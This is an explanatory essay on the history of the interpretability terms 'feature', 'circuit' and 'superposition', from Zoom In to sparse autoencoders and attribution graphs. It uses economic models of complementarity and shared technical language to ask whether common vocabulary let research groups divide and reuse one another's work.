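# Features, circuits and superposition: has a shared vocabulary helped interpretability researchers build on each other's work?

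## What do "feature", "circuit" and "superposition" mean, and where did the words come from?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts turn an input into an output. Its researchers rely heavily on three words. A *feature* is roughly one thing a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in a picture or a reference to a famous person in a text. A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which some of them produce others. *Superposition* occurs when a layer of the network holds more features than it has dimensions, which causes some overlap between them.

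Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at the AI company OpenAI brought the words together in March 2020 in *Zoom In*, which set out a programme for studying image-recognition networks neuron by neuron. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, later applied the words to language models, and other groups adopted them. Rough definitions were enough for the words to spread, and the definitions are still rough. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive".

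### Neurons, weights and directions

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is the first list, and each *layer* computes a new list from the one before it. Each entry in a layer's list is a *neuron*, and its value for a particular input is the neuron's *activation*. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The usual one in this literature is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good. No engineer chooses the weights, so nobody knows at the outset what any given weight is for. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the same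 series as *Zoom In*, compares finding out to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions.

A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, the layer's *activation space*. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest. To measure an input along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its neuron's weight and adds the results. Two directions are *orthogonal* if moving along one doesn't change the measurement along the other. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually orthogonal directions, a limit that is important for understanding superposition.

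### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by assigning each token a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back, so each token's list is a running total of the layers' contributions so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

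Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. *MLP layers* (for "multi-layer perceptron") process information within one position in the text, and *attention layers* move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel. Each head computes how much every earlier token matters to the current one, and copies a transformed part of the information at those positions to the current position.

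An MLP layer is an ordinary layer of neurons. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers a reason to study the neurons individually. There is no similar reason to study individual coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate all of them, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before.

### "Zoom In"

*Zoom In* focused mainly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Most interpretability work at the time aimed at a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the weights between them, as biologists had studied cells once they had microscopes. They made three claims: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into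 circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called *universality*.

They labelled all three claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's last claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They meant their own claims both as empirical statements about networks and as normative ones about "how it's useful to understand them". If networks turn out to have no fundamental units, the empirical claim is false, but a researcher might still do well to look for features. When someone writes years later that features are the fundamental unit, readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether the writer is reporting a finding or recommending a method.

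The essay's glossary defines a feature more exactly, as "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that assigns a single number to each possible input. In the essay's examples, features are directions, and often single neurons. Almost anything counts as a feature under this definition, including a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, which the glossary calls a "polysemantic feature". The essay's substantive claim is about *meaningful* features, which respond to a property that people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and its edges connect nodes in adjacent layers, each carrying the weight between the two nodes it joins.

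Curve detectors were the most detailed example. These neurons, in an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. An image optimised to excite one of these neurons fills with curves. The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle, and as such a photograph rotates, the neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.

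The weights fit this reading. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights from an earlier detector of similar orientation trace the shape of the curve across the grid, while the weights from one of opposing orientation are inhibitory. These detectors and the weights connecting them form a circuit in the glossary's sense. The circuit is small enough to test by building a copy, and few interpretability claims of the time had passed so direct a test. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand, following the algorithm they had found in the network. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

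Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the researchers could rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars. They called such neurons *polysemantic*. (A neuron that responds to only one thing is *monosemantic*; the term in the 2020 glossary is "pure".) Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to studying circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine individually.

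Researchers introduced the word "superposition" in 2020 to describe a case of this kind. In one of a network's later layers, they found a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They were surprised that the next layer had no dedicated car neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The network already had a clean car neuron before it mixed the signal with others, so the mixing could not be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs. The researchers guessed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can recover which of the two is present, and the network can use the freed neuron for something else. At that point, "superposition" referred to a pattern in the weights of one network, and the explanation for it was a conjecture.

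The essay offered only what it called anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors, and a second family of neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, turned up in four different image networks. Universality affects whether one researcher can use another's results. If every network had its own features, a catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons would be of little use to someone working on a different model. If the same features recur, many researchers could contribute to what the essay calls a "periodic table of visual features".

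### A field without agreed definitions

Olah and colleagues had reason to want common terms, because they thought interpretability was what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field with no paradigm yet, whose members struggle to be productive as a result. Researchers did not agree on what to study, what methods to use, or how to judge the results. Those from deep learning tended to want benchmarks, while those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. The essay quotes the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying of the field, "I don't think we even have the right definitions."

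Researchers also disagreed about what neurons in image networks respond to. Some took it almost for granted that meaningful neurons exist, while others believed that the networks respond to little more than texture. Olah and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object. Circuits were supposed to help because they are small. From a claim about a dozen neurons, researchers can predict what will change if they edit a particular weight, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Olah and colleagues hoped that many small claims like this could eventually support claims about whole models.

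Distill, the online journal that published the essay, also opened its Circuits thread to outside articles on individual features and circuits and to critical commentary. Cammarata and colleagues report that by January 2021 more than 600 people were in the open Distill Slack workspace, where the project had a channel. That number is a sign of interest, but we can't tell from it how many of the 600 used anyone else's findings. Four years after the essay, Bereska and Gavves still described the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it lacked an agreed framework, and took the unsettled notion of a feature as a symptom.

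### The move to language models

Elhage and colleagues applied the words to language models in December 2021. They noted that the Distill work had no counterpart for transformers, and began one with the simplest models they could use, which had at most two layers and only attention heads. They left out MLP layers because they had made much less progress in understanding them. With no MLP neurons to serve as nodes, "circuit" now meant a path of matrix multiplications through an attention head.

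The term "superposition" carried over too, now supported by a count of neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons so far outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. All of them communicate through the same residual stream, so their signals would somehow have to share dimensions.

Olah had moved to Anthropic by then and is an author of both this paper and *Zoom In*. Because he had helped devise the vocabulary and brought it with him, its first transfer is weak evidence of its value to researchers who had no part in devising it.

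### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) introduced the definition of superposition that most researchers now use. A representation is in superposition when it has more features than dimensions. The definition no longer mentions cars and dogs or any particular pattern of weights, and it applies to any layer of any network. The paper also connects superposition to older ideas, including compressed sensing in mathematics and population codes in neuroscience.

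The authors illustrated it with a network small enough to draw. The input is a list of five numbers, *x*, each of which stands for one feature. The network squeezes the five numbers into two and then tries to restore the original five:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here *W* is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Each column is an arrow in a plane, and its direction represents that feature. The features differ in importance, so errors on some count more than errors on others. The authors varied *sparsity*, the share of inputs from which a feature is absent.

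When all features are always present, the trained network represents the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it keeps all five, and the arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

A small example shows why sparsity matters so much. If five arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart, represent five features and only feature 1 is present, a reading along arrow 1 correctly gives 1. Readings along the two neighbouring arrows give 0.31 each, and readings along the two far arrows give −0.81 each, although those four features are absent. Researchers call this false signal *interference*. The ReLU removes the negative readings, a negative bias removes the 0.31s, and somewhat longer arrows make up for what the bias subtracts from the true reading, so the output is correct.

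If features 1 and 3 are present together, their arrows add up to a shorter one that points exactly along arrow 2, so the output shows feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. When each feature is independently absent from 90% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 8% of cases, so the scheme causes few errors, but it would be useless if all five were always present.

Real layers have far more than two dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with *n*, so a layer could hold a great many features with only slight interference between any two. This geometry doesn't establish that trained language models do so. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

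Superposition is one possible explanation for the observation that some neurons are polysemantic. In the pentagon, each of the two coordinates changes with at least four of the five features, however the figure is rotated. Neurons in a layer with more features than neurons would similarly respond to several features each. Bereska and Gavves list two other explanations. Features may lie along directions that do not line up with neurons even though there is room for all of them, or noise during training may spread one feature redundantly over several neurons.

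Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. They tried to train models that had no superposition at all, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they consider a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average error (measured as cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. On this evidence, a polysemantic neuron is weak grounds for concluding that a layer is in superposition.

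### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

If features are in superposition, researchers cannot find them by looking at neurons one by one and need another way to recover their directions. Since 2023 the usual tool has been the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. In the main example of Bricken and colleagues, the SAE takes in the 512 activations of the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Its first half turns them into 4,096 numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Its second half rebuilds the 512 activations by multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers by its own direction and adding up the results along with a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. It also penalises the total size of the 4,096 numbers, which keeps most of them at zero. The researcher ends up with a dictionary of 4,096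 directions and, for each one, the inputs that activate it.

An entry in this dictionary is an *SAE latent*. Bricken and colleagues, like many others, call it a feature, though it is an open question whether latents are the same thing as the network's own units. Latents appeal to researchers because they seem easier to interpret than neurons. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, whereas they judged the typical latent to be interpretable.

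In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024, first released as a manuscript in September 2023), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of tool and started from the same hypothesis, that superposition is a cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues credit the line of work behind it as an independent response to the 2022 toy-model paper. Unlike in 2021, people who had no part in devising the terms were now using them.

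Once they had learned units to work with, Anthropic's researchers went back to circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's approach as finding features first and then the circuits in which they interact, the same order as the claims of 2020. The team trained a relative of the SAE to imitate the outputs of a model's MLP layers, then replaced those layers with it. From this replacement model they built *attribution graphs*, each covering one prompt. A graph's nodes are the learned units active on that prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Its edges give the estimated strength of each node's direct effect on another.

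For example, the graph for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote their first letters, and from there to the output "DAG". The replacement is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, its largest version produced the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. The first graphs also left out how attention heads select the tokens they draw on, which Kamath and colleagues tried to address four months later.

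Some researchers had begun to call the learned units "latents", but Ameisen and colleagues kept "feature" because it had long been used in neuroscience ("feature detectors") and machine learning ("feature learning"), and because they thought it better fit the units' computational role. The nodes of a circuit, which in 2020 had been neurons or directions in the network under study, now belonged to a second network that approximates it.

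Researchers also still use the more abstract sense from 2022. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) starts from the same toy model, defines each number in the input as a feature, and examines how many features the model learns to represent. If the model represents no more features than it has dimensions, their arrows can all be orthogonal. If it represents more, some arrows have to overlap.

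## How can shared terms make one researcher's work more valuable to another?

Finding features and tracing circuits are separate jobs that different people could do. The Anthropic team that produced the 2025 attribution graphs did both, so its members could agree among themselves on what a learned unit was. If two groups had split the work, the group tracing circuits would have needed good results from the other group and a clear account of what those results were. A shared vocabulary might make that arrangement worthwhile. Economists, who have studied similar problems in firms, use the term *complementarity* for the relation between two activities that raise each other's value.

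Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, take their definition from the economist Edgeworth. Activities are complements if doing more of some of them raises the return from doing more of the others. For a field that either does or doesn't do each of two things, this amounts to an inequality:

V(both) − V(second only) ≥ V(first only) − V(neither)

Two results are *complements* if each adds more value when the other exists. Mathematicians call a value function with this property *supermodular*. Suppose a catalogue of a model's features is worth 1 by itself, a method for tracing connections is worth 1 by itself, and the two together are worth 5. The catalogue then adds 4 if the method exists and only 1 if it doesn't. If two groups catalogue the same neurons in the same model, their catalogues are closer to *substitutes*. The first is worth 1, and the second might add 0.2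 as a check on it.

If good catalogues make circuit tracing more valuable, then good tracing methods also make catalogues more valuable, so evidence of complementarity can come from either side. In the lecture slides *Supermodularity*, Yildiz also distinguishes activities that make others possible from activities that make others more profitable. Nobody could study a circuit, as *Zoom In* defines it, without having some features. But a group could always find its own features, and a common vocabulary would then only save it time.

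### A model of the handoff

A simple formula shows what the vocabulary contributes:

V = s · f · c

Here *f* is the amount of work on finding units, *c* is the amount of work on tracing circuits among them, and *s* is the share of the units' meaning that is kept when one group passes them to the other. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the model is only an aid to reasoning.

One more unit of *f* adds s · c to the value. If *c* is 10, that is 9 when *s* is 0.9 and 5 when *s* is 0.5. Each extra unit of *c* raises the value of an extra unit of *f* by *s*. A vaguer vocabulary lowers *s* and so weakens this complementarity, even if the work on both sides is just as good. Vague concepts may still have other uses in a young science. Raising *s* adds f · c per unit, so clear terms matter more in a field where many people do both kinds of work than in one with few people.

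The formula also shows when two groups should split the work. Suppose each group has ten hours, and an hour adds one to either *f* or *c*. If each group spends five hours on each job and uses only its own units, no meaning is lost in a handoff, and each produces 5 × 5 = 25, for a total of 50. If one group spends all its time finding units and the other spends all its time tracing circuits, they produce 10 × 10 × *s* = 100*s*. Splitting the work is better only if more than half the meaning survives the handoff. The threshold would be lower if people got better at a job by doing more of it.

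Multiplying *f* by *c* assumes that each new unit can appear in many circuits. Olah and colleagues hoped for a similar multiplying effect from *circuit motifs*, patterns of connection that recur in many circuits, since understanding one motif would help researchers understand every circuit that contains it. The formula also gives a catalogue no value without circuits, which understates its value. Adding a term for the catalogue's separate value would leave the cross-effect at *s*.

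Losses of meaning compound as work passes between more groups. Suppose one group trains a sparse autoencoder, a second labels its latents, a third traces a circuit among them, a fourth tests the circuit by changing activations, and a fifth uses the result to modify the model. If each of the four handoffs preserves 0.9 of the meaning, 0.66 remains at the end, compared with 0.24 if each preserves 0.7. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 improves a single handoff by less than a third but nearly triples what remains after all four. This calculation assumes that nobody goes back to check. Researchers can read the code or contact each other, so some of the harm from a vague term is extra work rather than lost meaning.

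### Specialisation and its limits

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argues that the division of labour is limited more often by the cost of coordinating specialists than by the size of the market, the limit Adam Smith proposed. In the paper's model, a team divides a job equally among its members. As the team grows, output per person rises because people who concentrate on fewer tasks learn them better, but the coordination cost per person rises too. The team should grow until the extra benefit of one more specialist equals the extra cost, so anything that slows the growth of coordination costs makes further specialisation worthwhile.

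In one of their examples, a historian who specialized in a period of only a few years would know it extremely well, but would have to coordinate with specialists in the years before and after. Historians avoid much of this coordination by choosing longer and more self-contained periods. Another way to reduce coordination is for one person to learn both jobs, as economists do when they take law degrees. An interpretability team that finds its own features and traces its own circuits does something similar.

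Two parts of Becker and Murphy's argument make it harder to credit a shared vocabulary for specialisation. They count shirking and conflicts over shares of the output among coordination costs, and clearer words would do little to reduce either. They also expect specialisation to increase as general knowledge grows, so if interpretability researchers have become more specialised since 2020, the reason may be that there is more to know.

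### What a common code costs

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, treat a technical language, or *code*, as a way of sorting possible problems into groups, with one word for each group. A listener who hears a broad word must spend effort working out which problem the speaker means. People can learn only so many words, so an efficient code has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones. Two units with different common problems would therefore choose different codes. A shared code makes it easier for them to work together, but it suits each unit's own work less well.

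A common code can make communication harder for one group and no easier for another. Suppose researchers talk about neurons, directions and SAE latents but can learn only two words, and the effort of understanding a word equals the number of things it covers. Group A talks about neurons 80% of the time and about each of the other two 10% of the time. Its best code has one word for neurons and another for everything else, which takes an average effort of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Group B talks about SAE latents 80% of the time and about each of the other two 10% of the time, so its best code gives latents their own word and also takes an average effort of 1.2. If both groups use A's code, A's average effort stays at 1.2, but B's rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. The average across the two groups is then 1.55, and no other common code does better.

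In a firm, a manager could decide that cooperation is worth the extra effort and compensate B for the loss. Crémer and colleagues assume that an organisation can choose its code in this way. A research field has no manager with that authority, so a group that finds the common word awkward can give it a new meaning and keep using it.

In the model by Crémer and colleagues, a common code is more attractive when vague words are easy to interpret, when cooperation brings large gains, and when the units face similar problems. It is doubtful that researchers studying image networks and those studying language models meet the last condition, since the image networks of 2020 had nothing like an attention head. The alternatives to a common code are to keep separate codes and not cooperate, or to hire a translator. Using slightly different dialects with different colleagues is wasteful in the model,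 because a person can learn only a limited number of words and every special word takes the place of another. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong, but they expect the returns from additional dialects to fall steeply in practice.

The case for a common vocabulary gets stronger as the number of groups grows. If ten groups each use their own terms, translating directly between every pair takes 45 translations, while mapping each group's terms to a common vocabulary takes only ten. For twenty groups, the numbers are 190 and 20. But a result shared through the common vocabulary must be translated twice, first into that vocabulary and then into the second group's terms. If each translation preserves 90% of the meaning, 81% remains after both, compared with 90% after one equally good direct translation.

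The calculation also assumes that the groups do the mapping, but when two groups use the same word with different meanings, neither may notice that there is anything to translate. In a 2006 draft of their paper, Crémer and colleagues recount how two American fighter planes shot down two American Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing everyone inside. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but Army pilots did not, so they didn't think an order about aircraft covered them. The services also disagreed about what a key acronym meant and about the rules for electronic identification, so this one word was not the whole cause. But the case shows how a shared word with two meanings can be worse than two different words, which would have prompted somebody to ask what they meant.

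Their more encouraging example is the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre whose scientists and engineers could not understand one another's terms. In 2002 and 2003, it developed a common language based on statistical process control and reorganised its large projects around mixed teams. Coordination improved and took up less of managers' time. The account comes from an interview with the institute's director of sequencing operations, and the reorganisation may have caused some of the improvement he attributed to the language.

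### Undigested ideas

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which Chris Olah co-wrote before *Zoom In*, describes a group of *N* researchers who all try to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining an idea once and *b* hours understanding each colleague's idea, for a total of roughly *a* + *bN* hours per person. Better explanations raise *a* and lower *b*. If spending 20 hours on an explanation instead of 10 cuts each reader's time from two hours to one, the total per person falls from 210 hours to 120 in a field of 100 people, but rises from 20 to 25 in a group of five. This may be why small teams put up with rough terms that later cause trouble in a large field.

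When understanding everyone else's work takes too much effort, researchers narrow their interests to protect themselves. Becker and Murphy would see this increasing specialisation as a way of producing more. Olah and Carter warn that it can also be a sign of fragmentation, in which specialists no longer build on one another's results. We can't tell which has happened from the number of specialists alone.

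Olah and Carter use *research debt* to mean the explanatory work that a field has left undone. It includes poor exposition and ideas that nobody has properly worked out, at least in public. A new word makes it easier to refer to such an idea but doesn't make the idea easier to understand. "Superposition" was arguably such a word in 2020. The toy model of 2022 did more than the word had to lower *b*, the effort each reader needs to understand the idea, because it gave readers a definition and an example they could check by measuring. Olah and Carter call this kind of work *distillation* and complain that few people do it because other researchers don't treat it as a real contribution.

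### Why popularity is not enough

Many groups could use the same words without ever using one another's results. Citations are also weak evidence that researchers build on each other's work, because papers often cite work that had little influence on them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors across many academic fields how much particular references had influenced their papers. The respondents rated 17,154 references and said 54% had only a minor or very minor influence. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence on the citing paper rose with the cited work's citation count, but only from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000.

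Teplitskiy and colleagues also showed some of the authors how often each reference had been cited. Those who learned that a work had few citations rated its quality lower. Some of a famous paper's advantage may therefore come from its fame, and *Zoom In* and its successors came from prominent laboratories.

Interpretability research shows the same gap between citation and use. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examined 185,384 papers connected with two leading natural language processing conferences and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners. It defined interpretability and analysis broadly, so its results cover far more than features and circuits. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield, and 60% of respondents who didn't work on interpretability said it gave them research ideas. But the most influential papers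 outside the subfield tended to cite its findings without being driven by them.

Economists have a similar difficulty showing that two business practices are complements. If firms that adopt one tend to adopt the other, the practices may help each other, but *Complementarities in production technologies* (2012) points out that this approach "does not test actual performance". *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) shows that unobserved differences between firms can bias several of the usual tests. In interpretability, a well-funded laboratory might both adopt the new words and release tools that others can use, so the words and the reuse would appear together even if neither caused the other.

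### Four tests

To find out whether the words made results more valuable, one has to ask more specific questions:

1. Did researchers use another group's result as an input to their own work?
2. Could groups specialise in one stage and rely on others for the rest?
3. Could researchers compare results from different groups?
4. Would the reuse have happened without the shared words?

A result counts as an input to later work if that work would have had to change had the result been wrong. A group that traces a circuit among another group's SAE latents is using them as an input, but a group that only mentions them in its introduction is not.

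Specialisation by stage counts only when results actually pass between the stages. Otherwise it could be the fragmentation that Olah and Carter describe.

Shared terms help researchers check each other's results, even when nobody builds on those results. When two groups duplicate each other's work on the same model, the comparison can reveal a mistake, but only if they measure the same thing. If one group counts neurons that respond to a single property and another counts SAE latents, they could both report a number of "features" and have no way to tell whether they disagree.

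The hardest question is whether researchers would have built on each other's work without shared terms, because they can share a great deal without them. A direction is a list of numbers, and a researcher can load a file of directions whatever they are called. If a group reused a result through published code, the reuse was mostly due to the code, though a common term may have helped the group find it or understand what it was for. The most useful cases for answering the question are those in which researchers reused a result under a different name, or shared a name and still couldn't use the result. The answer may well be a matter of degree. In a survey by Mosbach and colleagues, most respondents thought that five years of progress in language processing would have been slower but not impossible without any findings from interpretability and analysis.

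## Did the superposition hypothesis let separate groups divide one problem between them?

To a considerable extent, it did. From 2022, researchers at several organisations worked on superposition in stages, using one another's results. A team at Anthropic built a small model of the problem. A team at the AI safety company Conjecture tested a possible solution on artificial data, two groups applied that method to language models, and others then enlarged, labelled, published and tested the results. The groups also duplicated much work, and when researchers tried the finished tool on practical tasks, simpler methods often did better.

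### A guess becomes a problem

In 2020 "superposition" was a guess about why one image network mixed its car signal into dog neurons, and it gave other researchers little to work on. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a toy network whose input features they had chosen themselves, which gave others more to work on. Researchers could check their answers against those known features, which they can't do with a language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

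The network that squeezed five features into two dimensions works for any number of features, and one line describes it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each entry of *x* is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which multiplies the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance, *Iᵢ*, and adds up the results over all inputs. In one experiment there were 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A version of the network without the ReLU learned the five most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse they were. With the ReLU, sparsity led the network to store extra features, as in the five-feature case, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions.

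The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows how much sparsity helps. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both as opposites, with positive numbers for the first and negative numbers for the second. Suppose both have an importance of 1, each is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, and there is no bias. A network that drops a feature makes an error whenever that feature is present, and its expected loss is *p*/3. A network that stores both makes an error only when both are present, and its expected loss is *p*²/3. At *p* = 0.1, these losses are 0.033 and 0.0033, so storing both makes the loss ten times smaller. At *p* = 1, the losses are equal. The best arrangement can switch abruptly as sparsity or importance changes, which Elhage and colleagues call a *phase change*.

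They also found that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive numbers and one for negative, so 40 neurons can compute only 20 exactly. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more inputs than it had neurons, though with some error.

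With this model in hand, they could say what it would take to deal with superposition. They define a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets researchers list all of a model's features or, equivalently, convert its activations into those of a larger model with a neuron for every feature. They proposed three routes:

1. Train models that have no superposition, for example by penalising the total size of the hidden activations. They expected this to make the models perform worse.
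2. Take an ordinary model and work out afterwards which directions its features lie along. This leaves the model untouched, but researchers must find many more directions than the layer has dimensions.
3. Combine the two, by training a model with less superposition so that its directions are easier to find.

A researcher could now choose the second route without having an opinion on the first, and could test a method on artificial data before trying it on a language model. But results on artificial data might not carry over to language models. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes that features formed in their toy models.

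### Outside researchers check the toy model

Elhage and colleagues invited comments from several outside researchers and published them with the paper. People at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere reported that they had reproduced some of the main experiments with their own code, working from the description in an early draft. Very little meaning was lost between the description and their code. The equation and the recipe for the data probably helped more than the word "superposition", because a programmer needs them to reproduce the experiments. These researchers had also discussed the preliminary results with the Anthropic team beforehand, so they were not a random sample of readers.

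Some of them did more than confirm the results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood found that the phase changes looked quite different if he replaced the ReLU with another function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, ignoring the bias, and found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had not expected. When both features matter and are often present, the network can give them similar weights and output something close to their average for each. If both are always present, this cuts the loss in the example above from 1/3 to 1/12. McGrath could make such a specific correction because he and Elhage's group were working on the same equation.

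Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer took the first route, changing the architecture and training of toy models until the neurons were monosemantic. They found that in some cases this might not reduce performance. Anthropic tried the same route with language models, but gave up after concluding that neurons could stay polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues published this reasoning along with the failed attempts, so others considering the route could learn what had gone wrong. Some researchers have since returned to it, training sparser models in other ways.

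### From artificial data to language models

The second route led to the sparse autoencoder. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published in 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge started from Anthropic's results. In their comment on the toy-model paper, they wrote that its findings and "the strategic picture it paints" had inspired the work, and that they were pursuing the second route.

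They invented a set of features, mixed them sparsely to produce artificial activations, and trained an SAE on the mixtures. The directions it learned were almost identical to the ones they put in. They also tried three ways of estimating how many features there were, including comparing the directions learned by SAEs of different sizes. When they applied the method to a small language model, the results were inconclusive, and they suspected that their SAEs were too small or undertrained.

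Conjecture received a definition, a way of making test data and a reason to look for the directions. It passed on a measure of success and a method that worked on artificial data. The measure is the highest cosine similarity between learned and true directions for each feature (1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are orthogonal), averaged across features.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the language-model problem in early 2023 with *Minor sparse coding update*, using a tiny model with six layers and a 16-dimensional residual stream. This time the language model's results looked much more like those for the artificial data, though the researchers stressed how tentative this was.

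Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers could read about the method but not run it. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy experiment and released code for others to test and extend. It also mentions a replication by Trenton Bricken, whom Conjecture had thanked for comments on its report and who later became the first author of Anthropic's SAE paper. So Conjecture turned an idea from Anthropic into a method, which Anthropic then took up.

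Huben and colleagues, including Sharkey, applied the method to real language models. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of MLP and attention layers. They judged the latents with an automatic labelling system from another group, OpenAI. In this system, a language model describes what activates a neuron, and a score measures how well the description predicts the activations. By this score, the latents were on average more interpretable than neurons or the directions found by other methods. The latents also let the researchers identify more precisely what the model used for a particular task. OpenAI had built its system for neurons, but it worked on latents with little change because the input in both cases is text with a number for each token.

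Anthropic's study was larger, although the model was simpler. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of activations from their one-layer transformer. They had tried several established algorithms for the same problem, but chose the SAE partly because it could handle that much data. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover information that the model could not use. They thought an SAE was less likely to do this because it is built much like an MLP layer.

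Their most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher looking only at neurons would have missed the latent. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random start, its SAE had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

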